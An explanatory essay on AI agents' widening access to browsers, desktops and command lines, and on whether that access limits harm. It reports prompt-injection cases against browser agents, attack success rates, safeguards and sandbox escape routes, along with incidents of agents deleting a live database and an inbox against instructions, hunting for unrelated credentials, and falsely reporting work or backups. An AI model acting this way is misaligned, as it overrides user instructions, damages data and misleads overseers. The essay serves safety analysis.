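# How AI agents' access to tools, computers and services widened in 2025, and whether it still limited harm

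## How AI agents get access to the world, and why that might limit harm

An AI agent is an AI model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that the model can take actions as well as write text. During 2025, AI companies and their users connected models to web browsers, desktops, command lines and thousands of outside services, many of them through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for such connections. Before that, most people knew language models through a chat window, where a model could write a bad email but a person had to send it.

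The change bears on a common argument in AI safety, here called the access argument: a model can act only through what people connect it to, so the access they grant limits the harm it can do. The argument is appealing partly because it would hold even for a model with bad aims, and methods for checking a model's aims are still imperfect.

### The agent loop

Suppose someone asks an AI agent to move Thursday's meeting with Dana to Friday afternoon. The application that receives the request passes it to the model along with a list of tools, which are functions the model can call to read, analyse or change something outside itself. The list gives each tool's name, a plain description and the inputs it takes. In this case there are two tools, one that reads calendar events and one that changes them.

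The model writes a few lines in a fixed format, with the name of the reading tool and Thursday's date. These lines are only text until the application picks them out and sends a request to the calendar service under the user's login. The service returns Thursday's events, the application adds them to the text so far, and the model runs again on all of it. This time it writes a call for Friday's events. After receiving that result, it writes a call to the changing tool, with the meeting's identifier and a new start time of two o'clock. The application executes that call too, which moves the meeting. On the final pass, the model writes an ordinary sentence to the user with no tool call, and the loop ends.

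Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a documentation page for developers building on its Claude models, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer specifies which operations are available, and Claude determines when and how to call them. Some tools run on the developer's machines and others, such as web search, run on Anthropic's servers. In both cases, ordinary software processes Claude's call before it takes effect. That software can drop the call, pause to show a permission prompt asking a person to approve the action, or execute the call inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it.

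In *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a survey of published agent tools, Merlin Stein of the UK AI Security Institute uses "action space" for the set of actions an agent's tools allow it to take. Stein distinguishes action tools, which change something (they edit a file, send an email, move money), from tools that only read or reason. Stein also distinguishes narrow tools, which do one fixed thing, from general-purpose tools, such as a browser or a command line, which open an unconstrained environment where an agent can do most of what a person could. General-purpose action tools widen the action space the most.

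A list of a model's tools can be misleading, because the model can often reach the same resource in more than one way. Stein gives the example of ChatGPT, which can reach a user's Google Drive files through a dedicated Drive tool, through a browser tool plus the user's password, or through a code tool plus the access tokens that programs use to log in. A user who declines the Drive tool may have allowed access through the browser without thinking about it. A better guide is granted access, which is everything people have connected a model to or permitted it to use, including passwords and computers. Researchers call this a model's affordances. Apollo Research's *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (2023) defines affordances as the resources and opportunities in a system's environment through which it can affect the world, and adds that they determine which of its capabilities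 it can currently use.

Access also exposes agents to attackers. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in content an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task to the attacker's. For example, a stranger might send the user a calendar invitation whose description tells any AI assistant to pass on the week's appointments. The assistant reads the description while moving a meeting, and the model processes it like any other text. Stein points out that access matters in two ways here. An agent that can reach the open web is more likely to come across such instructions, and it can act on them only if it has a tool to do so.

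### Access, ability and disposition

Even a model disposed to do harm may do none, because it lacks access (no tool leads to the thing it would damage) or the ability to carry out its plan. A model with both access and ability may not be disposed to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses nearly the same division for its gravest case, loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only with extreme sacrifice or not at all. According to the report, this would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and deployment in an environment that gives the opportunity.

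Harm of this kind requires access, ability and a tendency to try, but its absence doesn't show which of these, if any, was missing. Suppose a calendar assistant has run for a year without leaking anything. It may have had no way to send information out, been unable to put the necessary steps together, or had no tendency to try. A person may also have caught an attempt, or a leak may have gone unnoticed. How long the safety lasts depends on the reason. If only access was missing, it ends when the user connects an email account. If ability was missing, it lasts until the provider switches to a better model. A good disposition might survive both changes, though a prompt injection can still give the assistant a harmful goal.

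Testing can partly separate the three by varying one and holding the others constant. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) used benchmarks to measure four propensities, including risk aversion, and found that systems with similar capability profiles differed in their propensities in ways that predictably changed how well they did on tasks. A score for ability is therefore a poor guide to disposition. A poor result also doesn't prove that a system lacks an ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes competence from performance, and a system can have a competence that it fails to show during a test.

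Test results also become less reliable when an agent's access changes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that tests may leave out the tools, permissions and combinations of components that determine what a system does in use. A safeguard may therefore never have been tested under the conditions it has to work in. The paper notes that these gaps create uncertainty but do not prove that a dangerous hidden capability exists.

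The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, makes the same three-way distinction. The code is a voluntary way for providers of AI models to comply with the AI Act. An appendix to its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, lists potential sources of systemic risk under separate headings for capabilities, propensities and affordances. The ability to use tools is listed under capabilities. The first entry under affordances begins with "access to tools (including other AI models/systems)" and also covers access to computing power and physical systems, including critical infrastructure.

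The distinction has practical consequences for signatories of the *Code of Practice*. A provider must update its Model Report, the document that justifies to the EU's AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. Measure 7.6 gives "access to additional tools" as an example of a change that can do so. If the provider makes such a change deliberately, it must update the report before putting the changed model on the market. Apollo Research had made a similar recommendation in 2023, that proposals to change a system's affordances be audited. But the signatories are model providers, so these commitments don't cover a firm that connects the same model to its own payment system, and the provider may not learn that the firm has done so.

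### The case for access as a limit

The access argument is strongest when it assumes nothing about the model. Even a very capable model with bad aims produces only text, and every effect on the world passes through software that people wrote and permissions that people set. They can base those permissions on what they are willing to lose, and widen access in stages as evidence of good behaviour comes in. On this view, nobody needs to solve the problem of the model's disposition before using it, because a mistake about disposition can do no more harm than the access allows.

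Stein writes that the underlying model determines an agent's tendency to misbehave, but "whether this tendency turns into harmful actions depends on the tools available". Misaligned agents have blackmailed their users in simulations, and agents in real use have mistakenly deleted live databases and exposed patient records. Stein attributes these incidents to tools for irreversible actions, which let the agents send emails, execute code and modify databases. Stein adds that an agent with only reasoning tools cannot act for itself but can still deceive the person who reads its output.

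Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, has turned this reasoning into advice. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* first recommends assessing and bounding the risks upfront, and lists the scope of an agent's actions among the factors that affect those risks.

The fullest explanation of why people would keep AI agents' access within bounds is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It accepts that AI capabilities are likely to increase indefinitely but denies that this determines who is in control. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. The danger, as they describe it, is that growing capability leads to growing power, which leads to loss of control. Writers who worry about superintelligence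 tend to treat the first step as inevitable, so they concentrate on aligning the powerful systems that result. Narayanan and Kapoor want to stop growing capability from leading to growing power in the first place.

Most of their methods come from ordinary engineering. These include least privilege (the security principle that an actor gets access only to what its task requires), audits, monitoring, circuit breakers that halt a system past a set threshold, and designs that make changes reversible. They have little faith in human approval of every action. In most settings, they think, it gives up so much of the benefit of automation that either the human becomes a rubber stamp or a less safe competitor wins.

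They also argue that organisations would behave sensibly. "Long before a system would be granted access to consequential decisions," they write, it would have to perform reliably in less critical ones. Their example is a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or steals, its owners shut it down and redesign it, and it never gets a more important job. They take seriously the possibility that a deceptive model might behave well until it had enough power, but they treat this as an engineering problem in which defenders have advantages, such as being able to examine the system's internals.

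This last part of the case is a prediction that institutions will give agents access after they have proved reliable, and evidence could contradict it. Companies might instead grant access because a competitor has, or because a tool is convenient and the first few weeks went well. The essay reported no examples so far of rapid AI adoption in consequential tasks, but it did not analyze military AI. It also conceded that an agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss, though it treated that mainly as a problem of concentrated power.

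### What happens when someone runs the output

*Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* challenges the idea that a model without access, or without aims, is a safe starting point. The 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, tells a story about someone who has built a text predictor with no wants, no lasting memory and no way of acting. The builder asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it suggests buying them online. Asked for a better way, it returns a short command-line script. The script queries the model for a list of ideas, queries it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs whatever code comes back.

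The protagonist reads the script and decides not to run it. The post then describes what might have happened otherwise. The script might have crashed or placed many unwanted orders. In the worst version, copies of the model write code to coordinate one another, spread to other machines, and improve the whole system until nobody can control it. None of this requires a hidden motive. The model produced an agent because an agent is a very effective answer to the question, and a model good enough at finding effective answers will find it. If the owner forbids the model to call itself, the next answer is to call a different model.

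One reader on the Alignment Forum complained that the post presented a high-level intuition as an argument and was too abstract to be useful. This seems right for the later stages, where the post gives little reason to expect coordination from a few lines of script when a crash is just as easy to imagine. But the first stage needs no speculation. The protagonist is safe because a person reads the output and declines to execute it, whereas an agent loop executes output by default. The application that moved the meeting ran three pieces of model output in a row, and the user saw none of them.

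This does not refute the access argument. Somebody still has to run the script, and the post acknowledges that refusing to run it would be much harder if an intelligent agent were working to get it run. But the reply undermines any confidence based on a model having been harmless in conversation. Safety then depends on the habits of whoever runs the output, and people become less careful when the output is good.

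### Five conditions

The access an AI agent is granted limits harm in practice only if five conditions hold. If one of them fails, the model may still lack the ability or disposition to cause harm, but access is no longer what prevents that harm.

1. Each grant is narrow. This is least privilege again, and it is harder than it looks even for a calendar. A tool that can add guests to a meeting can usually make the calendar service email them an invitation, with whatever text is in the description, so the tool that moves meetings may also be a tool that sends messages to strangers. A browser or a command line is hardly a narrow grant at all.

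2. The person who grants access knows what the grants permit in combination. A tool that reads private documents cannot leak them, and a tool that sends email has nothing private to send; an agent with both can do what neither allows alone. Twenty tools have more than a million possible combinations. The granting is also usually spread over several parties. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper from OpenAI, describe a scheduling assistant for which OpenAI supplies the model and connects it to a code environment, another firm builds the application and the email template, and a customer sets the goals. None of the three need have the whole picture.

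3. Someone checks the consequential actions. Shavit and colleagues recommend human approval for decisions such as large irreversible payments, and identify two difficulties: the person may lack the context to understand what they are approving, and many requests in quick succession leave little time to consider each. A second AI system can do the checking faster. It reads the same material as the agent, however, so one prompt injection could hijack both. Users can also switch the checks off, and Stein notes that the coding agent Claude Code has a mode that skips permission prompts.

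4. The person who grants access means no harm. Access controls serve whoever sets them, and an attacker will set them generously. Narayanan and Kapoor do not claim otherwise. In their example of a phishing campaign, the model gets a series of innocent-looking tasks, such as writing a persuasive email, and only the attacker's own code contains the plan that joins them. They therefore look for protection downstream of the model, in email filters, browser warnings and staff training. Those defences may work well, but they limit what an attack achieves, whatever access the attacker has given the model.

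5. The model gets no access that nobody gave it. A failure here is the most damaging for the argument, because it makes the premise false: the model has then acted through something people did not connect it to. Shavit and colleagues warned that existing sandboxes might not hold highly capable agents. They also described a route that needs no technical flaw, in which an agent that may send email, but may not take some other action, writes to a person and persuades them to take it. Carelessness can have the same effect. In the story about the paperclips, the programs spread to other machines because the computer's record of past commands still contained one that showed how to log in.

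## Agents that operate a browser or desktop: from Operator to ChatGPT Atlas

The assistant that moved a meeting had two tools that a programmer had written for one calendar service. Computer use replaces such tools with a screen, a mouse and a keyboard. Anthropic first offered this to developers in October 2024. A year later, paying subscribers could have an agent work in the same browser they used for email and banking.

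### How computer use works

Computer use follows the same loop as the example of moving a meeting, but with screenshots instead of calendar data. Google DeepMind's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (2025) describes a version in which the model receives the user's request, a screenshot and a history of recent actions. The model returns one action, usually a click or some typing, and then receives a new screenshot.

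Suppose the screenshot shows the home page of a train company. The box marked "From" appears 412 pixels from the left edge and 230 from the top, so the model writes a call to click at that point. The application clicks there. The next screenshot shows a text cursor in the box, and the model writes a call to type "Leeds". A list of stations drops down, and choosing one takes another screenshot and another click. This continues until the task is complete, an error occurs, or the user or a safety check stops it.

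The model learns whether a click worked only from the next screenshot. If a cookie banner has covered the button, the model has to notice the banner and close it. OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), which introduced the model behind the company's Operator agent, describes the model reasoning in text between screenshots about what it has seen and what to do next, so that it can correct itself. The computer it controls can belong to anyone. The programmer Simon Willison tried Anthropic's first version on the day it came out and noted in *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability* (2024) that developers had to provide the computer themselves.

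An agent can also read a page's underlying structure. The browser turns the page's code into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model, which includes headings, links, boxes and buttons, many with labels. An agent that reads this tree as text can identify a button by name instead of judging where it sits on the screen, which is more exact on a well-built page. But some desktop programs expose no usable tree, and some pages draw their contents as a single image. The tree may also contain text that isn't visible on the page, where an attacker can hide instructions. Many products combine the two methods.

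### Any software a person can use

Before computer use, connecting a model to a service usually meant writing a connector, code that translates the model's calls into requests the service accepts. The service had to offer an interface for programs, and someone had to think the connector was worth writing. Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) presented computer use as teaching the model general computer skills instead of making a specific tool for each task. OpenAI made the same case for Operator three months later. This generality is still a selling point. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era': OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, describes a model that works across browsers, spreadsheets and desktop applications without a dedicated integration for each.

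Agents that operate a browser or desktop help most with software that nobody would have built a connector for. Anthropic's 2026 announcement of its browser agent, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, gives internal dashboards, legacy systems and vendor portals as examples. A small firm's twenty-year-old stock database may have no interface for programs, but an agent can use the same on-screen buttons as the staff.

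A connector also limits what an agent can access, and computer use removes that limit. The calendar tools could only read and change events, because those were the two functions their author had written, and their login could be limited to the calendar. An agent that operates the screen can do whatever the logged-in person can do, including things its user has never thought of doing. The owner of the stock database can't decide what the agent may do there either, because its clicks look the same as an employee's.

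### From a developer's test machine to the user's own browser

Six releases between October 2024 and October 2025 moved computer use from developers' test machines into everyday browsing.

Anthropic released computer use on October 22, 2024, as an experimental feature for developers. The model still had trouble scrolling, dragging and zooming, and Anthropic advised starting with low-risk tasks. On January 23, 2025, OpenAI opened Operator to subscribers on its most expensive individual plan in the United States. Operator worked in a browser on OpenAI's machines. The browser started with none of the user's logins, so the user decided which sites to sign in to.

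ChatGPT agent followed on July 17, combining Operator's visual browser with a text browser, a command line and connectors to services such as Gmail. OpenAI shut Operator down on August 31, according to Wikiwand's *OpenAI Operator*.

Agents then moved into the user's own browser. On August 26, Anthropic announced Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, with a pilot for 1,000 subscribers. It can read pages, type, click and fill in forms using the user's existing logins. Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Computer Use as a preview for developers on October 7, when Google was already using versions of the model in some of its own agents. On October 21, OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas, a complete web browser with ChatGPT built in, at first only for Macs. Its agent mode lets the model act in the user's tabs.

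Operator users granted access one site at a time, for example by signing in to a train company's site through Operator, whereas turning on an agent in Atlas or Chrome could give it access to every site where the user had chosen to stay signed in.

### How well the agents worked

The usual test of computer use is OSWorld, a set of tasks in real desktop software, such as downloading a course's lecture slides into an open folder. A typical task takes a person about two minutes, and people complete 72.4% of the tasks. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves reported the results in the table's first two rows. The last four rows are official results for a later version of the test, OSWorld-Verified, as reproduced in Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026).

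| Date of result | Model | Test | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OSWorld | 14.9% (22.0% with more steps) |
| January 2025 | Operator's model | OSWorld | 38.1% |
| July 2025 | Operator's model | OSWorld-Verified | 31.3% |
| July 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4 | OSWorld-Verified | 43.9% |
| October 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | OSWorld-Verified | 62.9% |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | OSWorld-Verified | 86.0% |

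Operator's model scored lower in July than in January because the test and its conditions had changed, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. Google DeepMind reported only browser and mobile results for its October model, which it had not yet optimised for controlling a desktop. On the 2026 leaderboard, the best complete agent system, which can write code as well as click, reached 90.2%.

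These scores come from unsupervised work. One OSWorld prompt that OpenAI reproduced gives the model the computer's password and full authority to act, and includes the line "I won't be watching so please don't ask for confirmation."

By 2026 the test had become too easy to separate the best models. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the research group XLANG Lab and collaborators, replaced it with 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, fully completed 20.6% of the new tasks and scored 54.8% when partial progress counted. Scores rose quickly over the summer. OpenAI's September launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a partial score of 72.6% on the subset of tasks that need no internet connection. Steel.dev, which tracks such results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9% partial and 41.7% complete, but warns that Anthropic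 modified the tasks and the grading. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra at 47.5% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 46.9% on Agents' Last Exam V1.1, a different test that covers long professional workflows. The best agents now manage nearly nine in ten short tasks but less than half of the long ones.

The tasks that agents fail to finish matter as much to the access argument as the ones they complete. In early 2025, agents' limited ability protected users to some extent, since an agent that couldn't work a drop-down menu was unlikely to reach the payment page. An agent that earns half the credit on a 1.6-hour workflow gets much further before it goes wrong. *OSWorld 2.0* found that the models handled individual clicks well but dropped constraints the user had stated, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work. In a real account, an agent that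 makes these mistakes may submit the form anyway.

### Booking a train

A user whose browser is signed in to their usual sites might ask an agent to book the 9.15 from Leeds to London on Tuesday. The agent opens the train company's site and selects the train and a seat. The company emails a code to confirm the login. The agent opens the user's inbox in a second tab, copies the code into the first, and completes the booking as asked, paying with the card saved in the account.

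The permission that made this possible also reaches:

- the user's email, where the agent can read old messages and send new ones in the user's name. Since many sites reset a forgotten password by email, the inbox can open other accounts too;
- the bank, if the user is signed in there. The agent could see the balance and begin a transfer, although the bank may ask for approval on the user's phone;
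- the employer's systems, such as a shared drive, a personnel portal or a customer database. The employer gave that access to an employee and may not know that an agent now has it.

A narrow grant for booking a train would be one tool that searches timetables and another that buys a single ticket below a set price. Asking an agent to book a train does not narrow the browser's permissions, and the browser still accepts any click on any page. The first of the five conditions, that each grant is narrow, therefore fails by default when an agent works in a logged-in browser. The second is also hard to meet, because the same grant lets the agent read private material and send messages out.

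Some tasks do need wide access, however. One *OSWorld 2.0* task is to claim back a work expense. The agent has to follow a tutorial, use the employer's old reimbursement portal, read receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and respond when a new email changes the situation. An agent confined to the portal could not do it. But the benchmark's tasks involved an average of only 2.44 applications or services each, so most jobs need a small part of what a logged-in browser contains, though it is hard to know beforehand which part. A careful user could set up a separate browser profile signed in only to the train company and the inbox, but that would take longer than booking the train and would still give the agent access to the inbox.

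### Safeguards

The makers knew they were giving these agents broad access, and each restricted it in some way. Operator could not open sites on a blocklist, which included many gambling sites, adult entertainment, and drug and gun retailers. The model declined banking transactions and asked the user to confirm before it placed an order or sent an email. On sensitive sites such as email, a "watch mode" required the user to supervise. A second model monitored the screen and paused the agent if it detected suspicious content.

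Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* describes similar safeguards. Users could grant or revoke access site by site, and Claude asked before publishing, purchasing or sharing personal data. Anthropic also blocked Claude from websites for financial services, adult content and pirated content. Google DeepMind let developers remove actions from the list its model could take, and provided a separate service that assessed each proposed action before it ran. OpenAI let users run Atlas's agent in a logged-out mode, without access to their accounts.

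Only some of these safeguards support the access argument. A blocklist works whatever the model is disposed to do, because ordinary software stops the page from loading. Operator's confirmations, however, relied on OpenAI having trained the model to ask for them. If that training failed, or an attacker persuaded the model not to ask, the user would not be asked. The refusal to do banking was also trained behaviour. Both measures may have worked well in practice, but they depended on the model's disposition.

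Blocklists also have a weakness, because they allow every site that isn't listed. In the train example, Anthropic's list blocked the bank but not the inbox or the employer's systems. An allowlist, which limits the agent to approved sites, is much closer to least privilege. Anthropic offers allowlists to administrators at companies that use the 2026 version. Individual users get site-by-site permissions, which are weaker because they depend on the user to keep access narrow.

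Confirmations have become rarer. In the full release, a classifier, a separate model trained to tell safe actions from unsafe ones, compares each action with the user's request and blocks those that don't match. Anthropic makes this automatic approval the default in the side panel of its Cowork product, although users can go back to approving actions themselves. The change may well be an improvement, since people easily slip into approving actions without checking them. OpenAI's figures for its own version also suggest this. On an internal benchmark of computer-use tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, where lower is better, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 22.0% alone and 4.3% with an automatic reviewer. GPT-6 Astra scored 2.4% and 1.8%. Switching to the newer model lowered the score more than adding the reviewer to the older one, which is good news about the newer model's disposition but provides little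 information about access.

### Attacks on Claude for Chrome

Anthropic published unusually specific figures on how often prompt injection worked against its browser agent. Willison (2025) gave the company credit for devoting most of its announcement to the security risks.

The August 2025 test had 123 cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Anthropic ran them all in an autonomous mode in which Claude took most actions without asking permission, so the results measure the model and its filters but not the user's ability to refuse an action. Without the new safeguards, 23.6% of attacks succeeded. In one successful attack, an email posing as a message from the user's employer asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene" and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. Claude deleted the user's emails while processing the inbox.

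Anthropic then revised the model's standing instructions, blocked certain categories of sites, and added early classifiers that looked for suspicious instructions and unusual requests for data. The attacks' success rate fell to 11.2%. It fell from 35.7% to zero on a separate set of four browser-specific attack types, which included form fields hidden in the page's structure and text in a tab's title.

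The 11.2% is the share of attacks that succeeded, not the share of browsing sessions that end badly, and most pages contain no attack. But an attacker can send more than one email. If each attempt had an independent 11.2% chance, ten attempts would give about a 70% chance that at least one worked. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because a model that resists one version of a trick will probably resist a close copy. A sensible attacker would therefore vary the attempts.

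In November 2025 Anthropic tested again with an automated attacker that combined techniques known to work and had 100 attempts in each environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4, the attacker succeeded 13.8% of the time with no safeguards, 10.7% with the safeguards from the August launch and 2.0% with improved ones. The August safeguards had halved the success rate in the August test but cut it by less than a quarter in this one. Claude Opus 4.5 with the improved safeguards had the lowest rate, 1.4%. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% rate "represents meaningful risk" and that no browser agent is immune to such attacks.

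The next round of tests supported this caution. For the 2026 release, Anthropic retired the test it had first developed for the pilot, because none of that test's attacks succeeded against its newest models. It replaced them with stronger attacks written by professional testers, which succeeded 16.7% of the time against Opus 4.5 with the best safeguards of November 2025. The set-ups differ somewhat, but the rise from 1.4% to 16.7% is probably mostly due to better attacks. With the 2026 safeguards, no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5, all in what Anthropic calls low-severity scenarios.

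This is a large improvement, and a user of the 2026 version is far safer than a member of the pilot was. Still, a low score on one set of attacks was a poor guide to the score on the next, and more attacks will come. Any of these attacks would have done little harm if the agent could reach only the train company.

### Agents that keep their access

In 2025 a user typically gave a browser agent one job and stopped it when the job was done, but the personal agents of 2026 stay connected. OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people install on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps, can browse the web, manage files, run code and operate desktop programs. OpenAI's Dots can browse, send email and make purchases on their own initiative, through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI launched them in September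 for its higher tiers and opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on December 2. Mark Zuckerberg said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for Meta's rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026).

In the train example, an agent with standing access can use the inbox overnight, not only during a browser session that the user watches and then closes. It reads whatever arrives, including messages from strangers.

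An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described on the social network X how an OpenClaw agent had begun rapidly deleting her inbox, although she had told it to confirm with her before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on. By her account, the agent had earlier done well on a small test inbox. Her real one was much larger, and when the conversation became too long for the model's working memory, the software condensed it and dropped her instruction. The agent could still delete mail because its permission to do so had never depended on that instruction.

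## Coding agents with a command line: Claude Code, Codex and the Replit deletion

OpenClaw can run code on its owner's computer as well as manage an inbox. Programmers had been giving agents that ability since early 2025, usually through a command line, a window where a person types commands and reads the computer's output. A coding agent has a tool for sending commands and reading the output, which it uses in the same loop as the calendar assistant. The tool looks simpler than a browser, but there are commands that can change almost everything on a computer and much of what a company keeps on rented servers.

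### What a command line permits

An operating system usually can't distinguish an agent's commands from a person's. Unless otherwise restricted, an agent can run any program its user can, including programs that delete folders, query databases or rent servers. It can also install software and write and run new programs, so a list of its tools reveals little about what it can do.

Stored credentials extend this reach beyond the machine. Programmers keep passwords and access tokens in configuration files so they don't have to log in for each command, and an agent's commands can use them too. OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox security* warns that code written by an agent can access the files, credentials and network available in its environment. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error during a task and began searching configuration files for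 other tokens. The user had not meant those tokens for the task, but the agent's granted access included them because they were on the machine.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a failing test for an online shop. The test checks the date on an order placed in Madrid at half past midnight, and the date comes out a day early. The agent runs the test, reads the error and opens a log file, which shows that the shop's code uses London time. The agent then installs a time zone package, edits four lines of code to use it, and reruns the test, which passes.

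The programmer would have had trouble listing these actions in advance. Nobody knew that the job needed a time-zone package until the agent had read the log, and a general permission to install packages is broad, since installing a package can run a script that its author wrote. Permission to run the tests is also broader than it sounds, because tests are programs in files that the agent may edit, so it can put any code in them and run it.

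In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can list commands that the agent may always run. When a user turns on automatic mode, the software drops any rule that permits all commands, all scripts in a language such as Python, or a package manager's run commands. Each of those rules would let the agent execute arbitrary code. Anthropic concedes that "any list will inevitably be incomplete".

The alternative is to restrict where commands run rather than which ones. An agent in a sandbox can run any command, but only on the files in one folder and without a network connection. This is probably the closest a command line can come to a narrow grant of access. It also gets in the way of ordinary work. Without a network connection, the agent in the example could not have downloaded the time-zone package.

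### The 2025 releases and their default limits

Anthropic released Claude Code on February 24, 2025, as a limited research preview. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* describes an agent that can edit files, write and run tests, use command-line tools and send finished code to GitHub, a code-hosting site. Willison (2025) thought the agent was extremely powerful because it could both edit and run code, which let the model test its own changes and try again. On April 16, OpenAI released Codex CLI, which Willison said looked like OpenAI's version of Claude Code. OpenAI followed on May 16 with a cloud version of Codex that ran on its own machines. Google released Gemini CLI, another open-source command-line agent, on June 25.

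Anthropic and OpenAI chose different default limits, and OpenAI later changed some of its own.

| Agent | Default at launch | Later default |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Keeps the user "in the loop at every step", in Anthropic's words | Asks before running commands or changing files; the sandbox is optional |
| Codex CLI | Reads the project's files; asks before every edit and almost every command | Edits files and runs commands in the project folder without asking; asks before writing elsewhere or using the network |
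| Codex in the cloud | Works in an isolated container with the internet off | The same, but users can turn the internet on |

The local version of Codex now asks for approval less often and restricts the agent more. OpenAI's instructions for the early version described a "full auto" mode that let the agent run commands without approval, but blocked network access and limited changes to the working folder. On a Mac, the operating system enforced these limits, but on Linux there was no sandbox by default, and OpenAI recommended that users set up a container themselves.

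By 2026 Codex had a sandbox on Linux too. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* recommends the more permissive default in the table only for folders under version control, which lets programmers recover earlier versions of a file. It recommends read-only access for other folders. Codex also write-protects the directory that stores a project's version history, so programmers should still be able to restore earlier versions if an agent damages the current files.

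Claude Code's default instead depends on the user reading each request and refusing the bad ones. An approved command runs with the user's own access unless the sandbox is on. Both companies also let users remove the limits. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists a built-in profile called "danger-full-access" that lifts Codex's local restrictions.

OpenAI's *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), the safety document released with the cloud version of Codex, describes the damage an ordinary mistake could do if the agent were not in a sandbox. With network access, it might accidentally destroy data in a remote database. On a user's own computer, it might destroy local files. OpenAI therefore ran the agent in a temporary container and cut off internet access once the model took control. The container could go online only before then, to fetch the project and install the software it needed.

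These limits were the only option for 18 days. On June 3, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the company began letting users give the agent internet access while it worked, though access remained off by default. There were good reasons for the change, as the time-zone package suggests, but whether a mistake could reach a remote database now depended on each user's settings.

### How Replit's agent deleted a live database

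Replit lets people build and publish software by describing what they want to an AI agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days building an app with it. He liked it a great deal at first. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports that he ran up $607.70 in extra charges in three and a half days and didn't mind.

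The agent had direct access to the app's database. Software teams normally keep at least two databases, one with dummy records for development and a "production" database with the real ones. Lemkin's app used a single database for both. In its own account, SaaStr calls this the biggest problem and admits that the team had never imagined development and production shared a database. The condition that people know what they have given an agent permission to do had therefore failed before the agent did anything wrong.

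Lemkin had also declared a freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system, and had told the agent to change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, he warned it eleven times in capital letters. The agent nevertheless ran commands that deleted the records of 1,206 executives and almost 1,200 companies from the database. Lemkin reported the loss on X on July 18.

When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent wrote that it had panicked after its queries came back empty. Fortune (2025) and other outlets repeated this as a confession, but the agent's account is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A model generates explanations of its past actions the same way it generates any other text, and they can be wrong.

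The agent then falsely told Lemkin that he couldn't restore an earlier version of the database because it had destroyed them all. He tried the restore function anyway, and it worked. SaaStr describes the claim as a lie and an attempt at concealment, but also reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation about backups. Not knowing about the backups would explain the false claim just as well. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide described the restore function, including its use for database changes, so Lemkin could have looked it up.

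Replit's agent wasn't the only one to make false reports of this kind. OpenAI found in early testing that Codex, given an impossible task, would often claim to have finished it. With additional training, it correctly admitted failure in 85% of artificial test cases, up from 15%. Even so, a user with a damaged database would be unwise to rely on the agent's account of the damage. Lemkin told Fortune that he would challenge such a claim next time.

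The Stack was sceptical of the affair, noting that Lemkin had not published his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, and that "production" was a grand word for a quickly built pet project. Both points are fair, and the missing prompts make it hard to judge how clear his instructions were. But these points matter less for the question of access, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database and said this "should never be possible".

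The freeze was only text in a conversation, like Summer Yue's instruction to her inbox agent, and no software enforced it. Lemkin tried again to impose a freeze on July 20, and by his account the agent broke it within seconds.

### What Replit changed

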